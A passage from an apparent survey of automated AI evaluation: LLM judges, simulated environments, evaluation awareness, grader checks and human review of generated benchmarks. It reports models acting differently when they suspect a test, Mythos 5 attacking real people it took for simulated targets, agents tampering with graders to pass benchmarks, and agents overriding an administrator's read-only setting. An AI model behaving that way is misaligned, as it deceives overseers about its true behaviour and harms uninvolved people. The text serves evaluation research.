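It equals 1 if the two orders are identical and is about 0 if they are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Other models did much worse, with 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Forty transcripts are enough to show that Opus 4.1 broadly agrees with the human scores. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with them is about 0.72 to 0.93. The interval for Sonnet 4.5 is about 0.54 to 0.87, so the evidence that Opus matches the human scores more closely is weak. Because both models scored the same transcripts, a direct comparison is somewhat more precise than the overlap suggests. Both clearly match the human scores better than GPT-OSS-120B does.

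The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four each, which is too few to show that the judge is reliable for any particular behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which are easier to rank than transcripts that all score between 4 and 7. They had refined the judge's instructions by looking at the two Claude models' mistakes, and they suspect this is partly why those models did well.

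The elicitation rate can also be wrong even when the rank correlation is high. Suppose a human gives four transcripts 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is 25% by the human's scores and 75% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human most often at the two ends, which is reassuring for clear cases but less so for those near the threshold.

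Scores also depend on which model plays the environment. Gupta and colleagues had four models play scenarios that Opus 4.1 had written, and used Opus 4.1 as the judge each time. For the habit of growing enthusiasm, the altered model scored about six points above the original with most of the players, but only one point above when GPT-5 played the user. A low score can therefore mean that a model behaves well or that the simulator was bad at provoking the habit.

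Other settings can change how models compare. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work, then repeated the test with different settings. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts. It was 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did, a value that chance could produce with four models. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three changed, so a choice among those three could depend on how the test was set up.

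### Keeping a made-up world consistent

A shop built in code stores the price of a blender in a database, but when a language model simulates the shop, the price exists only in the transcript, and the model has to find it again each time it matters. The model also has to work out what each action changes. A refund changes the order, but it should also change the customer's balance and the day's revenue, even if nobody asks about either until much later.

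Current models are poor at predicting how an environment will respond to an action. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 items from software, office tools, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item gives the model the history of an interaction and one final action, and the model has to predict the response. The researchers got the correct answers by running the action in real software.

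GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6%, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4%, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked 41% of the items, which Saban and colleagues counted as failures. Claude passed about 45% of the items it answered. Two models trained specifically to simulate environments scored 14.5% and 5.2%. The second comes from Patronus AI, which built the benchmark.

Accuracy depended heavily on how far the effects of an action reached. The shop examples below are illustrations, not items from the benchmark.

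| What the action changes | Example in the shop | Average success of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Looking up an order | 43.5% |
| One thing that it names | Changing the address on order 1047 | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | Cancelling two listed orders | 27.5% |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | A refund that also changes the day's takings | 5.1% |

The last figure probably understates how well the models track side effects. Nearly all of those items are long audits that ask for many values at once, and one wrong value fails the whole answer. Success also fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but this drop disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template. Few of those comparisons involved very long histories, so they don't settle whether distance itself lowers success.

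The mistakes can be hard to spot. In one game, the player tried to craft an object eleven turns after using up a quota. The real game refused, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted a normal success message. Anyone reading only that step would have found the reply convincing. The equivalent mistake in the shop would be granting a second refund on an order that had already reached its limit.

GlobeBench sets a stricter standard than Bloom needs in one respect, because the model has to match a particular piece of software. In Bloom, a made-up shop can charge any price for a blender as long as the price stays the same. But each GlobeBench item tests only a single step with a correct history. In a real simulation, the history contains the simulator's own earlier mistakes, and GlobeBench doesn't measure how these build up.

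Such mistakes can make a score inaccurate. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the wrong order, but the simulated order system later shows that it refunded the right one. If the agent then tells the customer that the right order was refunded, it is reporting what it sees, but a judge could mark it as hiding a mistake. In training, the agent could learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Simulated environments are also less repeatable. When Gupta and colleagues ran scenarios five times each, scores varied little for those that almost always or almost never provoked the behaviour, but varied a lot for those in between. Averages over a whole set were fairly stable. Bloom therefore supports claims about a rate across 100 scenarios better than claims about what a model does in one of them. It is also poorly suited to experiments that change a single word and keep everything else fixed, except in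 one-message tests, where researchers can fix the exact wording.

Simulated and code-based shops are useful for testing different things. No money moves in a simulated refund, and there is no database to check afterwards, so Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to find out whether an agent really completed a task or wrote working code. The owner would need the code-based shop to test whether an agent refunds the right customer. A conversation may be enough to test whether it flatters customers or hides its mistakes, and Bloom can produce hundreds of different conversations without anyone building a new shop.

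### Models that suspect a test

An order that costs 40 dollars at one step and 45 at the next may also reveal to the agent that the shop isn't real. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists inconsistent tool responses, implausible users and obvious bait among the avoidable signs of a test. Other signs come from the task itself. A test of whether an agent abuses its authority has to give it some, and an unusual amount looks suspicious.

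This is a problem of validity, meaning whether a test measures what it should. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In Gupta and colleagues' 2025 comparison, only four of the 16 models repeatedly indicated that they thought they were being tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4.

The rates are now much higher. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one such test. AISI published its results on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

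A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour when it had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine transcripts of its automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

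Two experiments offer some evidence, and they seem to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

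*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

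These results may be compatible. In the added line, peralice announced a test and also said that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a model's guess about what the examiner wants matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. A count of how often models suspect a test would then be a poor guide to the size of the error in the score, and wouldn't show its direction.

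Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

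### Making the scenarios more realistic

The simplest remedy is to discard the worst transcripts. Bloom's judge can score each one for realism and for signs that the model suspected a test. In a test of Sonnet 4.5's preference for its own work, discarding the worst transcripts slightly raised the elicitation rate. But a judge that reads transcripts can only catch suspicion that the model puts into words.

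Petri 2.0 is designed to keep the model under test from suspecting that it is being tested. Before each message reaches that model, a classifier checks whether a real user or tool could plausibly have produced it, and sends it back for rewriting if not. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenario instructions, adding specific names, places and background so that the model playing the environment had less to invent. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%.

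Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that some models missed the bait, which the researchers had placed later and surrounded with ordinary material to make the scenarios more natural. A lower score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model never noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

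Another approach is to give the simulator real material to copy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. In tests of whether models cheat on their tasks, this raised the "realism win rate", a measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly. Either suspicion had little influence on cheating, or the improved scenarios were still artificial enough to make the models suspicious.

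Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on called Dish that runs the model under test inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The product supplies its own system prompt and tools, so Petri's auditor no longer invents them. Dish supports only a few coding products, which gives up some of the breadth that made simulation attractive. It couldn't test the shop's refund agent unless someone first connected it to the software the shop uses.

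## Automatic checks on generated environments

A score on a generated task is informative only if the task meets five conditions: it runs, an agent can solve it, its grader accepts right outcomes and rejects wrong ones, it tests what it is meant to test, and it has no shortcut. A generated shop, for example, can run without errors even if its task requires a refund that nobody could complete, or if its grader gives full marks for refunding the wrong customer.

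### Five ways for the shop to go wrong

The shop's refund tool might crash whenever an order has an empty comment field. Calling the tool on a range of orders, including unusual ones, would probably reveal this, but starting the server wouldn't.

Suppose a refund tool runs but requires a payment number that no other tool returns. Each tool passes its own test, yet no agent can issue the refund. Replaying a reference solution should expose the problem, unless its author copied the payment number from the database, which the agent can't see. It also helps to have an agent attempt the task from the instruction alone.

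A grader can be too strict, rejecting an agent that writes "40 dollars" because it looks for "$40.00", or too lenient, like the one described earlier that accepts a double refund. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that a grader should pass before anyone relies on it. The grader must accept the reference solution, accept some sample attempts and reject others, and give the same verdicts when run three times. The most demanding test is to delete one of the grader's checks and see whether the verdict on any sample attempt changes. If deleting the shop's check for a single payment changes no verdict, the samples don't include a double refund, so that check hasn't been tested.

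Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model can write graders from scratch. They ran eight coding agents on the same model, GLM-5.2, and gave each one the task and its environment but no reference solution. They then compared the resulting verdicts with those of official graders that had passed the tests above, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, seven ordinary coding agents scored between 0.16 and 0.73. An eighth agent, Veritas, scored 0.79. It adds guidance on what information the grader will have and a library of rules that the tasks don't state, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks played no part in its design, Veritas scored 0.47.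 If half of the attempts deserved to pass, Veritas's scores would correspond to agreement on about 89% and 73% of attempts. When the graders produced verdicts, they mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions.

When a strict grader fails an agent, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the task is at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives its auditing model a rule for deciding. The failure counts against the agent if it ignored a requirement that the instruction clearly states, and against the task if the agent would have to guess what the tests check, even if the agent also made mistakes.

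A task can measure the wrong thing even if its grader is perfect. For example, if the owner wants to know whether the agent follows the refund policy, but the policy allows every refund that the tasks request, an agent that grants refunds without reading the policy will get full marks. Adding a version of each task that differs only in that the policy forbids the refund fixes this, because an agent that ignores the policy will fail one of the two versions.

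Finally, the shop might keep the expected final database in a file that the agent can open, or let the agent edit the grader itself. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders ran inside a container that the agent or its code could modify, and they accepted the output without verifying it. Running the grader somewhere the agent can't reach would prevent this exploit. Evaluators can look for others by having a model try to cheat, or by reading the trajectories for signs that an agent already has.

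### AGNI's checks on an altered task

AGNI, the software that Singh and colleagues built to alter existing command-line tasks, tests most of these conditions. It is meant to show whether an agent can adapt when one of its assumptions stops being true.

AGNI starts with a task that has a reference solution. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads all the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on that the instruction doesn't guarantee. For example, an agent may save its work in a directory called /workspace, assuming it can write there. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would break such assumptions, then implements the most promising ones. Each change comes with an adapted reference solution. The instruction stays the same, so the agent isn't told about the change.

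In this example, the change makes /workspace read-only. AGNI would keep the altered task only if it passed four checks:

1. The old reference solution fails. It tries to save its file, the system refuses, and the grader returns 0. If it still succeeded, the change wouldn't matter to the task.
2. The adapted solution succeeds, for example by restoring write access before saving the file.
3. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint about the change, and succeeds at least once.
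4. GPT-5.5 reads those attempts. Every successful one must show the agent dealing with the change, and none may involve cheating, such as tampering with files that the grader reads. A single attempt to cheat disqualifies the task, even if the attempt failed.

The first two checks are that the old solution $S$ fails in the altered environment $E'$, so $G(S, E') = 0$, and that the adapted solution $S'$ passes, so $G(S', E') = 1$. Running the code settles both, so neither depends on a model's opinion. The third check is that GPT-5.5 can solve the task within eight attempts. It is needed because the model that wrote $S'$ knew what had changed, whereas an agent has to find out. This check also limits the difficulty, since AGNI discards any task that GPT-5.5 fails, even if a better agent could solve it.

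AGNI keeps the original benchmark's grading criteria, including any faults in them, and does not test the grader in the same way. A grader that accepts only the usual route to a solution would reject valid solutions more often in AGNI than in the original benchmark, because AGNI's changes force agents to take another route.

Singh and colleagues count restoring write access to the read-only directory as a successful adaptation. In a real company, however, an administrator might have made the directory read-only on purpose, and an agent that undid this would be overriding the administrator. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may take harmful actions or break constraints while completing a task, and they recommend evaluating how it behaves as well as whether it succeeds.

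Seven models were tested on altered tasks from three sources, with five attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts before and after the tasks were altered.

| Source of tasks | Pairs | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1 → 53.4 | 97.0 → 74.5 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 93.2 → 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2 → 39.8 | 88.8 → 79.7 |

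GPT-5.5 scored highest of the seven models on the original tasks in all three sets. It also scored highest on the altered tasks in two sets, but Kimi-2.6 beat it by 0.2 points in the third, Endless Terminals.

These drops could mean that agents adapt badly or that the altered tasks are partly broken. When Singh and colleagues told agents exactly what had changed in the Endless Terminals tasks, but not how to deal with it, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Knowing about a change wouldn't help with an impossible task, so most of the drop is a failure to adapt. The rest may come from changes that are hard to work around even when the agent knows about them, or from faults that the checks missed.

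The analysis of trajectories found that GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 noticed something was wrong in about 80% of attempts on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 then successfully changed its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, and Grok in only 47.1%. In one TB-Lite task, AGNI stored log files in a different text encoding, so a normal search for "ERROR" found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, repeated the search and still reported zero errors.

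GPT-5.5's scores are harder to interpret. AGNI selected tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, which raises its scores, but aimed the changes at assumptions in GPT-5.5's attempts, which lowers them. The changes seem relevant to the other models too, since in each test set at least 90% of every model's attempts touched the altered part of the system, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided it.

### Checking that an agent should stop

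Running a solution can prove that a task is possible, but not that an agent should refuse a task, because there may be a legitimate way to complete it that nobody has tried. This problem affects *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Its generator, AbstainGen, writes tasks in pairs. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask a question.

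In the first version of one pair, the user gives a booking code and asks the agent to find the matching boarding pass and save the attached ticket. The second version leaves out the code, and the inbox contains several plausible boarding passes, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero because it fails one version of every pair.

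In AbstainGen, GPT-5.4 writes the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, reviews them. Ordinary code first checks the structure of each task, for example that every tool in the plan exists. Claude is then given the task and the earlier rejected attempts, and scores the task against a list of criteria. For the version where the agent should act, AbstainGen also runs the planned tool calls one by one in the real environment and rejects the pair if any call fails.

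For the version where the agent should stop, a critic from the other model family looks for a legitimate way to finish the task. Suppose the shop's refund tool is broken and the agent is supposed to report the failure. If another tool can return 40 dollars to the same card, the task is invalid because the agent can still finish legitimately. Liu and colleagues apply this rule to email, where a broken forwarding tool isn't a reason to stop if the agent can read the message and send it on with another tool. If the critic finds no legitimate way to finish, the task is more credible, but the critic may have missed one.

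No human curated AbstainGen's catalogue of 42 environments. A coding agent wrote each one and revised it until the code loaded, every tool responded to a trial call, the sample data loaded and saved correctly, and the number of tools matched the plan. These checks, like Agent World Model's, show only that the code runs. Replaying the planned calls would catch some logic errors, but plans average only 3.6 calls and environments average about 13 tools, which leaves much of the code untested.

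Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 finished task pairs and rated 96%, 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On 16 of the 263 pairs, nearly every model completed the first version and at most one stopped correctly on the second. These pairs may be the most revealing in the benchmark, or their expected answers may be wrong, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

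### Faults that get through

Agent World Model has weaker checks. In the audit mentioned earlier, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of the 100 environments it examined. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the same environments, and it reported bugs in 83%. But GPT-5.1 judged that bugs made only 14.0% of the tasks impossible to complete, and Claude put the figure at 11.5%. Although these rates are similar, the two models may not have flagged the same tasks.

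Most bugs leave most tasks usable because an agent never encounters them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only about seven of an environment's roughly 35 tools per task. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value, and 14% to operations that broke a database rule. A refund tool that crashes on an order number of zero can still refund order 1047.

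The number of bugs is a poor guide to the number of unusable tasks. GPT-5.1 found 4.13 bugs per environment in Agent World Model and only 1.82 in its rival EnvScaler, but it judged 57.1% of EnvScaler's tasks to be blocked. Agent World Model's developers made this comparison, but *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* provides independent support. It found an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 generated websites before repairs. Missing controls and workflow steps were among the less common defects, but they were the most likely to block a task.

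Impossible tasks usually distort scores more than they harm training. If 14% of tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 86%, and one that can complete 90% of the sound tasks scores about 77%. Every agent fails the same tasks, so the ranking may not change, but an owner who requires 90% before deployment would reject even the perfect agent. An agent that cheats could also gain an advantage, because agents can pass an impossible task only through a grading error.

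The problem gets worse when evaluators pick out the hardest tasks. Wang and colleagues found that each of their three models failed to solve between 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks at any point in training, and they present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the audit's estimates also hold for the training tasks, and no blocked task ever earned full credit, then roughly 40% to 60% of those unsolved tasks were impossible, and a benchmark made from them would largely measure the generator's mistakes.

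In training, an impossible task often has little effect. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, GRPO, has the model attempt each task 16 times and compares each reward $R$ with the group's average $\bar{R}$:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

A positive $A$ makes the choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all 16 attempts score 0, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the task and the developer wastes some computing time. An impossible task can still affect training, because Agent World Model gives 0.1 for partial completion. If some attempts score 0.1 and others don't, the model will learn from the difference. Wang and colleagues also warn that blocked tasks cut exploration short and penalise agents for the environment's faults.

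Another of their experiments suggests that bad grading does more harm to training. They trained models with three kinds of grader: a language model that read only the trajectory, code that checked the database and the final answer, and Agent World Model's usual combination of the two. The table gives percentage scores for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Grader used in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
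|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| Language model only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| Both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

The combination did best on all three benchmarks. On τ²-bench, this model did worse after training with either half alone than with no training. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't show the same drop, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measures the graders only indirectly, through the models they helped to train.

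In a more direct test, three models each judged five times whether the task was complete in 100 trajectories. All five verdicts agreed for 90.8% of trajectories with GPT-5.1, 82.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% with Qwen3.5. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable enough for training. It shows that the verdicts are repeatable but not that they are correct, since a judge that made the same mistakes every time would also score 100%.

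### When the same model writes and checks the task

A consistent misunderstanding is especially hard to detect if one model family writes the task, solves it and checks it. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days", and a customer bought the blender 35 days ago but received it six days ago. The generator counts the 30 days from the purchase, so it writes a reference solution that refuses the refund and a grader that requires an unchanged database. The reference solution passes. A solver from the same family also counts from the purchase and passes, and a reviewer from that family flags no error. If the shop actually counts from delivery, an agent that correctly issues the refund will score 0.

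AGNI is exposed to this problem because GPT-5.5 does every job in the pipeline that requires a model. It finds the assumptions, designs and implements the changes, writes the adapted solutions, attempts the tasks and looks for cheating. It also rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using models this way may introduce biases that their checks can't fully remove.

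Running the code removes part of the circularity. If GPT-5.5 wrongly predicts that a command will restore write access, the command fails and AGNI rejects the solution, no matter how many copies of GPT-5.5 make the same mistake. Execution is strong evidence about whether a tool works, whether a sequence of calls reaches a given state, and whether the grader accepts that state. But it can't show that the state is the right one, as in the blender example, where all the code works as intended but the intended result is wrong.

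A second model family can catch such a mistake if it interprets the policy differently. How much this helps depends on how often the two families make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of faulty tasks. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faulty tasks get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. The real figure is probably in between, since different developers train their models on much of the same public text. The high ratings from AbstainGen's annotators are encouraging, but they reflect the whole pipeline and don't show how much the second family contributed.

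Models show little sign of being more lenient toward environments written by their own family. GPT-5 wrote the Agent World Model environments in the audit, and GPT-5.1 scored the feasibility of their tasks at 3.68 out of 5, while Claude gave the same tasks 3.99. Claude also reported bugs in 89% of the environments written by Claude, compared with 83% of those written by GPT-5. But a reviewer can report many faults and still miss the ones that the author also tends to miss.

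Models can also find faults that people miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a model's audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. The audit found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that model review adds to expert review, though it doesn't show how many defects both missed.

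None of these checks can establish what the shop's policy means. That information has to come from outside the pipeline, for example from the shop's owner. Even in the *Veritas* tests, Zhang and colleagues had to settle the case by hand whenever an official grader's verdict contradicted the intended result of a sample attempt.

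## Human verification of generated environments

A reviewer who knows a shop's refund deadline could catch a mistake about it in a generated task, because the reviewer's knowledge doesn't come from the model that wrote the task. Several developers have therefore had people check their generated environments.

The practice began with simpler tests. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, including questions that test whether a model expresses a desire to avoid shutdown. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the answer labels, sometimes more often than they agreed with the labels in comparable human-written sets. Each question was a few lines long, so a crowdworker could check all of it. An average environment in Agent World Model has about 2,000 lines of code, so reviewers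 would have to choose which parts to check.

### What reviewers can find

Reviewers can check a generated environment by reading it, attempting its task, comparing the grader's verdicts with their own, or judging how realistic it is, and each method reveals different faults.

Someone who reads the shop's instruction, policy and data might notice that the policy contradicts itself or that the task concerns an order that doesn't exist. Reading is quick, but it is unlikely to reveal that the refund tool crashes on an empty comment field. A reader who sees the solution next to the instruction may also miss that the instruction omits something the agent needs.

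A reviewer who attempted the task with only what the agent gets would find that gap, as well as a refund tool that requires a payment number no other tool returns. But an honest reviewer refunds the customer once, so they wouldn't find that the grader also accepts a double refund. Attempting tasks is also slow, taking a median of 1.6 hours per task in *OSWorld 2.0*.

To check the grader, a reviewer can look at what an agent did, decide whether it deserved to pass, and only then look at the grader's verdict. This shows where the grader is too strict or too lenient, but only for behaviour in the runs they review. The reviewer will miss the grader's errors if those errors result from a misreading of the policy that the reviewer shares.

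Judging whether an environment is realistic takes knowledge of the trade it simulates. A shop owner would notice if customers never misspelled their names or if every order arrived on time. Such a review doesn't show whether the code works, or whether a model will suspect it is being tested, since a model may react to signs that people overlook.

### Reviewing every environment

The smallest of three recent reviews covered ToolHazard-Bench, a generated benchmark that tests whether agents resist instructions planted in their data. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three master's students in computer science each review all 28 environments and 92 candidate tasks.

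The students compared each environment's data, tools and rules with its blueprint, and all 28 passed. They judged more than 99% of the tasks to be solvable. One unsolvable task in 92 would put the rate below 99%, so the figure is probably a percentage of the 276 individual judgments, in which case at most two were negative. To check the graders, the students judged the outcome of one randomly chosen agent run per task, and the graders agreed with them more than 95% of the time. If that figure is a percentage of tasks, they disagreed on at most four. A PhD student settled the disputed cases, and Mou and colleagues dropped five tasks as invalid or ambiguous, which left 87.

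GPT-4.1 had written the blueprints, so this comparison couldn't show whether a blueprint was right. The benchmark includes systems for hospital billing, emergency dispatch and medical licensing. If the blueprint for hospital billing contained a rule that no hospital uses, code that followed the rule would pass. The students did not check whether the environments were realistic, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that they may not capture how real company systems behave.

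*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger review, which found many more problems. The benchmark measures which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent favours. Neither value is the correct choice, so each task has a reference solution for each. Psychologists reviewed all 450 environments that remained after an automated cycle of testing and repair. They checked whether each environment was plausible and faithful to the task it came from, and whether its tools, data and rules were consistent with each other. They also checked whether each task's conflict was substantial and stayed implicit, so that the instruction didn't reveal what was being tested.

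| | Candidates | Accepted unchanged | Repaired | Rewritten | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 450 | 319 | 75 | 0 | 56 | 394 |
| Tasks | 5,120 | 3,642 | 558 | 135 | 785 | 4,335 |

The psychologists changed or removed 29% of the environments and 29% of the tasks. Some of these may have been duplicates, which were removed at the same stage. The criteria were also stricter than in ToolHazard-Bench, since a task could run perfectly and still fail because it presented no real conflict of values. Even so, passing an automated cycle of tests and repairs was not enough to make an environment acceptable to these reviewers.

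Dong and colleagues then had three psychologists rate samples of the remaining environments and tasks, 60 and 120 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Environments averaged 4.50 for realism and 4.25 for the consistency of their tools and data, with about 13% below 4 on consistency. The raters saw written specifications, not running software. Programs tested whether the environments worked by replaying all 8,670 reference solutions and having a small model attempt every task. The small model's attempts exposed one more fault in the benchmark. This division of labour makes sense because programs can find crashes at least as well as psychologists can, but judging whether a choice between loyalty and fairness is a real one requires a person.

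### Reviewing a sample

Reviewing every environment is impractical for the largest collections. In *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned scientific code from 7,110 public repositories into 97,659 environments. The agent has to reproduce an analysis in some and find an error in the code in others. If three people spent ten minutes each on every environment, the review would take nearly 50,000 hours of work.

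Zhang and colleagues instead had researchers with PhDs or equivalent experience review a random sample of 600, with three reviewers for each environment. At least one of the three had expertise in its scientific field. The reviewers did not see the automatic checker's verdict or the history of repairs, and they recorded their decisions before discussing them. An environment had to pass seven criteria:

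- The scientific problem is meaningful.
- The instruction specifies what a valid answer is.
- The computation is scientifically correct.
- The reference program carries out that computation.
- The data, program, answer and grader are consistent with one another.
- The program runs and reproduces the reference answer.
- The grader accepts the reference answer and rejects wrong ones.

The checks included running the program twice and giving the grader at least two wrong answers. Of the 600 environments, 573 passed. The other 27, or 4.5%, failed at least one criterion or could not be verified.

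Of the three designs, this one checks correctness best, because it combines expert reading with running the code and hides the automated assessment from the reviewers. But the reviewers saw the reference program, so the review doesn't show whether someone who had only the instruction could reach the same answer. The acceptance rule is unclear. The main text requires all three reviewers to approve an environment, while the appendix lets them discuss disagreements and refer unresolved cases to a senior reviewer, which could turn an initial rejection into a pass.

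From the sample of 600, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.1% to 6.5%, or roughly 3,000 to 6,300 environments in the whole collection. The standard formula used here assumes a simple random sample, but Zhang and colleagues reserved at least ten places for each combination of scientific field and task type. With ten fields and four types, that could account for up to 400 of the 600 places, so small fields have more weight in the sample than in the collection.

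A sample with no failures would still have left room for many bad environments. If a share $p$ of a large collection is bad, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss the bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 600$, this upper bound is 0.5%, or about 490 of the 97,659 environments. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten are bad, reviewers would have to check about 25,000 environments, a quarter of the collection, and find no bad ones.

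The same formula can be misapplied to ToolHazard-Bench. Students reviewed all 28 of its environments, so there is no sampling error for that set. But if someone used the result to predict how often the generator will fail in future, 28 clean checks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%, even if the new environments were similar to the old ones.

These calculations also assume that reviewers notice every fault. If POSEIDON's reviewers noticed only half of the faults, the true failure rate would be about 9%, or 8,800 environments, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. With a sample of 600, missed faults probably add more uncertainty than chance does.

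The 27 failures matter less because POSEIDON is used for training than they would if it were used as a test. Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on successful runs, so an impossible task adds no training data. A wrong reference answer can still do harm if the model that produces the runs makes the same mistake. This is plausible here because a DeepSeek model generated the environments and a larger one produced the runs.

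### Why agreement isn't accuracy

In the ToolHazard-Bench review, the students agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. Mou and colleagues cite this as a sign of reliability, but reviewers could easily agree this often without reading the tasks. Two reviewers who each rejected a random 0.5% of tasks would agree on about 99% of them, nearly always because both approved. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0 for them.

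Even careful reviewers can agree on a wrong answer if they all work from the same information. If the refund deadline in the shop's blueprint is wrong, any number of reviewers who check the code against the blueprint will approve the code.

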